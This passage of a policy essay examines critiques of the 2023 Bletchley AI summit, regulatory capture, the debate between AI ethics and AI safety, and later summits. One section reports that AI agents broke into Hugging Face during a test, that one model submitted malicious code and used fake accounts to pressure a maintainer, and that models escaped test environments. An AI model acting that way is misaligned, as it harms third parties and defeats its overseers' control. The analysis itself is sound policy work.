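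The Forum's workshop, the People's Panel, the Fringe chapter, the letter and the statement all called for the people affected by AI to have a voice. This was the only demand all five shared, though all but the letter also supported binding rules. The groups differed more over tactics. The letter's signatories protested from outside, the Fringe's partners worked alongside the government and the twelve insiders applied pressure from inside the summit. But the groups overlapped. Connected by Data ran the Forum's workshop, helped to coordinate the letter and organised the Panel, while the Ada Lovelace Institute was both a Fringe partner and a guest at Bletchley. Promising Trouble staged an alternative to the summit and then helped to write advice for the government.

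### The charge of regulatory capture

Many of these groups feared regulatory capture. The letter's signatories complained that frontier systems were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Damini Satija of Amnesty International UK said the agenda "clearly favours the interests of the tech industry". Three weeks later, Careful Trouble warned members of Parliament against "corporate capture".

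The insiders came closest to explaining how this could happen. They argued that treating a small part of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further and produce the wrong kind of regulation. This can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe, because if ministers define the danger as whatever the largest models might do, they need the companies that build those models to explain it and to help test for it. The voluntary testing plan had this weakness. AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* reports that Amba Kak praised the commitments but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

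In November 2023 the charge of capture was mainly a warning about the future, because Britain had not yet written any binding rules specifically for frontier AI. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture and a guest at the summit, did not consider existential risk a distraction, but according to Connected by Data he too said that powerful technology companies were capturing the agenda.

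The industry chapter of the Fringe paper further complicates the theory. Its contributors complained that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from AI's everyday effects, and they asked the government to prioritise public concerns about the present. They also wanted clear rules, which they hoped regulators would develop "through close partnership with industry". Companies could evidently try to shape an agenda about everyday harms as well as one about the frontier. Changing the subject at Bletchley would have offered little protection against capture without the independent research and enforceable law that the twelve insiders had asked for.

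## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since

The quarrel over Bletchley was part of an older argument. People who work in "AI ethics" study present-day harms such as biased decisions and surveillance, and ask who holds power over AI systems and who answers for their mistakes. People in "AI safety" worry more that advanced systems will escape human control or help somebody cause a catastrophe. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, published three weeks before the summit, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders called the two groups "reformers" and "doomsayers", and argued that their dispute was also about control, resources and accountability. The disagreement has lasted. In the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", while another thought it was people ruling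 out catastrophe as impossible. But experts as a group don't divide neatly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their three main worries from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%.

### Does extreme risk crowd out present harm?

Critics of the summit said that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from harms already happening. *Nature* had made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial: "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and answers it.

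On the day the extinction statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published it, told O'Brien of the Associated Press that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of current products while also starting on "potential catastrophes around the corner". Schneier and Sanders, though critical of the doomsayers, agreed that a civilisation can tackle more than one problem at a time. That is true, but ministers have limited money and parliamentary time, so Hendrycks's reply shows only that they could do both.

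The distraction argument also needs more steps than its supporters usually give. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), talk of extinction must first have some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that effect must then take attention from current harms. Both steps are doubtful. The paper offers a simpler account of the first, in which ChatGPT drew interest and investment into generative AI, and the faster development then made people worry more about existential risk. But it concedes that some distraction is possible when people talk only about future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

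Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

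The frightening headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause immediate harms rose slightly.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for the higher chance of a false positive. After the adjustment, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

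This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which frightened readers stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about governments. Reading five headlines is different from being lobbied for years, and people filling in rating scales can worry about every risk at once, while a minister has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

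The AI Security Institute's record is more relevant to government priorities. In 2023 the government promised that the institute would examine social harms as well as extreme ones. On 14 February 2025 it changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security", and its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether any plan remained for the harms no longer covered.

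Technology Secretary Peter Kyle defended the decision in Parliament. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The first claim may well describe what the staff did, but it doesn't fit the 2023 promise.

So a present-day harm did lose its place, as the critics had feared, but it is less clear that concern about extinction displaced it. The institute's new priorities included other present-day harms, such as fraud, cyberattacks and images of child sexual abuse, and it set up a team on criminal misuse. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, suggest that the government may have wanted to match the language of its American allies after Donald Trump's election. Their history of British policy also gives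 a stronger reason to doubt the distraction argument. From 2016 to 2022, politicians and regulators concentrated mostly on bias, transparency and jobs, with little competition from catastrophic risk, yet Britain still chose to rely on existing regulators instead of passing an AI law.

The attention to extreme risks has not produced a law about them either. Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but no bill followed. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the institute, which is not a regulator, depended on voluntary cooperation. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a law, including a legal duty to test models independently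 before release. He feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (2026).

The government has done more about some present-day harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October 2026 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help officials find out how AI security incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

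Overall, there is now an institute for catastrophic risks and a ban on some visible abuses, but rather little has been done about bias in ordinary decisions. To explain why, somebody would need to track the money, staff and enforcement that the government gave to each kind of harm before and after 2023, and check whether resources for one grew at the expense of another, which another survey wouldn't show.

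### Were the frontier risks speculative?

In 2023 they mostly were, and Hendrycks said so. He told O'Brien that the signatories were not worried about the chatbots of the day, and compared their warning to nuclear scientists' calls for caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. The early evidence on biological weapons was also modest. According to Ritchie and colleagues, studies suggested that GPT-4-level systems could slightly help a lay person carry out an attack but did not help an expert. OpenAI rated the risk from two later models, o1 and o3, as "medium".

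Loss of control looked even more speculative, and the evidence on it has changed most. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

The AI Security Institute had its own incident the same month. In a test with internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards disabled, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted.

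*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports of other attacks, by agents from American companies on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Narayan told Parliament that the government would create a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that recent incidents, including escapes from test environments, had damaged trust in AI.

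AI systems have since acted against outsiders in ways their developers hadn't intended, so anyone who said in 2023 that this wouldn't happen was wrong. The government was right to prepare for it in advance, and it's hard to see how a summit confined to hiring tools and chatbots would have helped.

The step from there to extinction is large. The agents at Hugging Face broke into one company's platform, which is far short of the lasting influence over people that the government's discussion paper had described. The institute had removed some of the protections that the public version of a model would have. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides the argument for extinction into three stages: AI improves itself rapidly, becomes far more intelligent than people, and then has goals that prove lethal. The 2026 incidents are mostly evidence about the last stage, and only about whether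 goals go wrong, not whether the result would kill everyone.

They don't offer much reassurance either. A system that ignores its limits becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and developers keep building more capable ones. Better evidence would come from tracking whether incidents become rarer or more serious as models improve, with normal safeguards on and nothing to suggest to the model that it is being tested. People could learn a lot about loss of control in general from that, but it could not settle the question of extinction, because conclusive evidence would come too late to be useful.

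The incidents also make the two camps harder to separate. Hugging Face was a present-day victim, and California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate. The lawsuit concerns corporate accountability, which had been the critics' subject all along.

### Is safety a technical or a social question?

Coldicutt's slogan was that AI safety is a social problem. The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, and their work is the best argument against taking the slogan too literally. Constantin reports that they found two OpenAI tools had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. A citizens' jury could not have discovered this, and a government that didn't know it would struggle to protect hospitals or banks.

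But testing a model in a laboratory misses harms that depend on who uses it and for what. Coldicutt's example was the algorithm that helped decide A-level results in 2020. Breese's newer example is a false intelligence report, produced with AI, that could have escalated into war. A tester could measure how often a model invents facts, but whether an invented fact reaches a military commander depends on the people and procedures between the model and the commander. Some effects may also take months to appear. Breese cites research linking daily use of AI with symptoms of depression, although the link doesn't show which causes the other.

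Persuasion falls between the two sides' concerns. Ritchie and colleagues note that OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1 and o3 covered their ability to persuade people as well as the risk from weapons. Evaluators can measure how persuasive a model is, but they can't determine from that whether political parties should be allowed to use it on voters.

The same gap exists for the most dangerous models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British policy, and the first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. Researchers can report how much a model helps an attacker, but nobody with democratic authority has decided how much is too much. The committee wants the government to make that decision, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. The MPs' main subject was frontier AI, but their position is close to Coldicutt's.

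In October, Narayan used a historical example to argue for technical expertise. Early laws to protect children in factories achieved little, he said, because the state couldn't enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The example supports his critics just as well, because the inspectors, unlike his institute, had a law to enforce.

Coldicutt had put power at the centre of her case. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. If so, the companies can influence British law without lobbying, because the government needs access that they are free to withhold. The fear may be exaggerated, since Britain is a valuable market and Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold there. Even so, it shows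 how the government's seemingly technical dependence on these companies can give them political influence.

People could make progress on this question by reviewing many real incidents to see whether a test before release would have caught each one. Britain doesn't collect the information needed for such a review. Companies have no general duty to report AI incidents, which is another of the committee's ten gaps.

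### Would a wider summit have achieved more?

The civil society groups had asked for a broader agenda and more seats for the people affected, and later hosts gave them some of this. The first follow-up summit, in Seoul in May 2024, stayed fairly close to Bletchley's subject, though its declaration added innovation and inclusivity to safety. Ritchie and colleagues recount that developers there, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to adopt frameworks for keeping the risks of their most advanced systems tolerable. The next two summits were much broader.

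| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agenda** | Frontier AI | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | People, planet and progress, with safety as one theme among several |
| **Civil society** | 46 organisations, under a heading shared with universities | A larger presence, after a public consultation | Many public sessions and an exhibition open to visitors |
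| **Main results** | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU, a plan for testing models, and a scientific panel | A statement by about 60 countries and a public-interest fund that began with $400 million | A voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries, and company promises on usage data and languages |

France called its event the AI Action Summit and dropped "safety" from the title. China signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The broader agenda therefore lost the support of two of the countries that mattered most to any agreement on advanced AI, including Britain, which had started the summit series.

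Blaming the agenda alone would be unfair. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was there to discuss opportunity rather than safety. A narrow summit on frontier risks might not have won him over either. A year later the United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose subject was even broader, so breadth did not rule out their support. The declaration committed them to little, which probably helped.

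The wider summits produced things that Bletchley had not. The Paris fund supports AI in the public interest, which is closer to what the Forum's workshop had wanted than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. In New Delhi, companies promised to publish more about how people use their models and to evaluate them in more languages. Coldicutt and McGrath had complained to the Lords about models trained mostly on English. Better testing doesn't fix the training, but it would at least show who gets a worse service.

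On the other hand, Bletchley's results have lasted unusually well. The institute still tests new models, and the scientific panel became the International AI Safety Report. It is easier to set up a specialised body at a small meeting with one subject, as the government argued at the time. None of these summits produced binding rules. At all of them, governments negotiated the declaration while civil society talked, exhibited or advised.

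So the comparison doesn't test what the critics proposed. They wanted workers and communities to have an equal say in what the summit was for, which a larger guest list doesn't give them. The summit planned for Geneva in 2027 could come closer to testing the proposal if its organisers adopt a citizens' track and let the citizens choose part of the agenda. Observers could then compare the participants' promises, and what they had done about them a year later, with the record of the earlier meetings.
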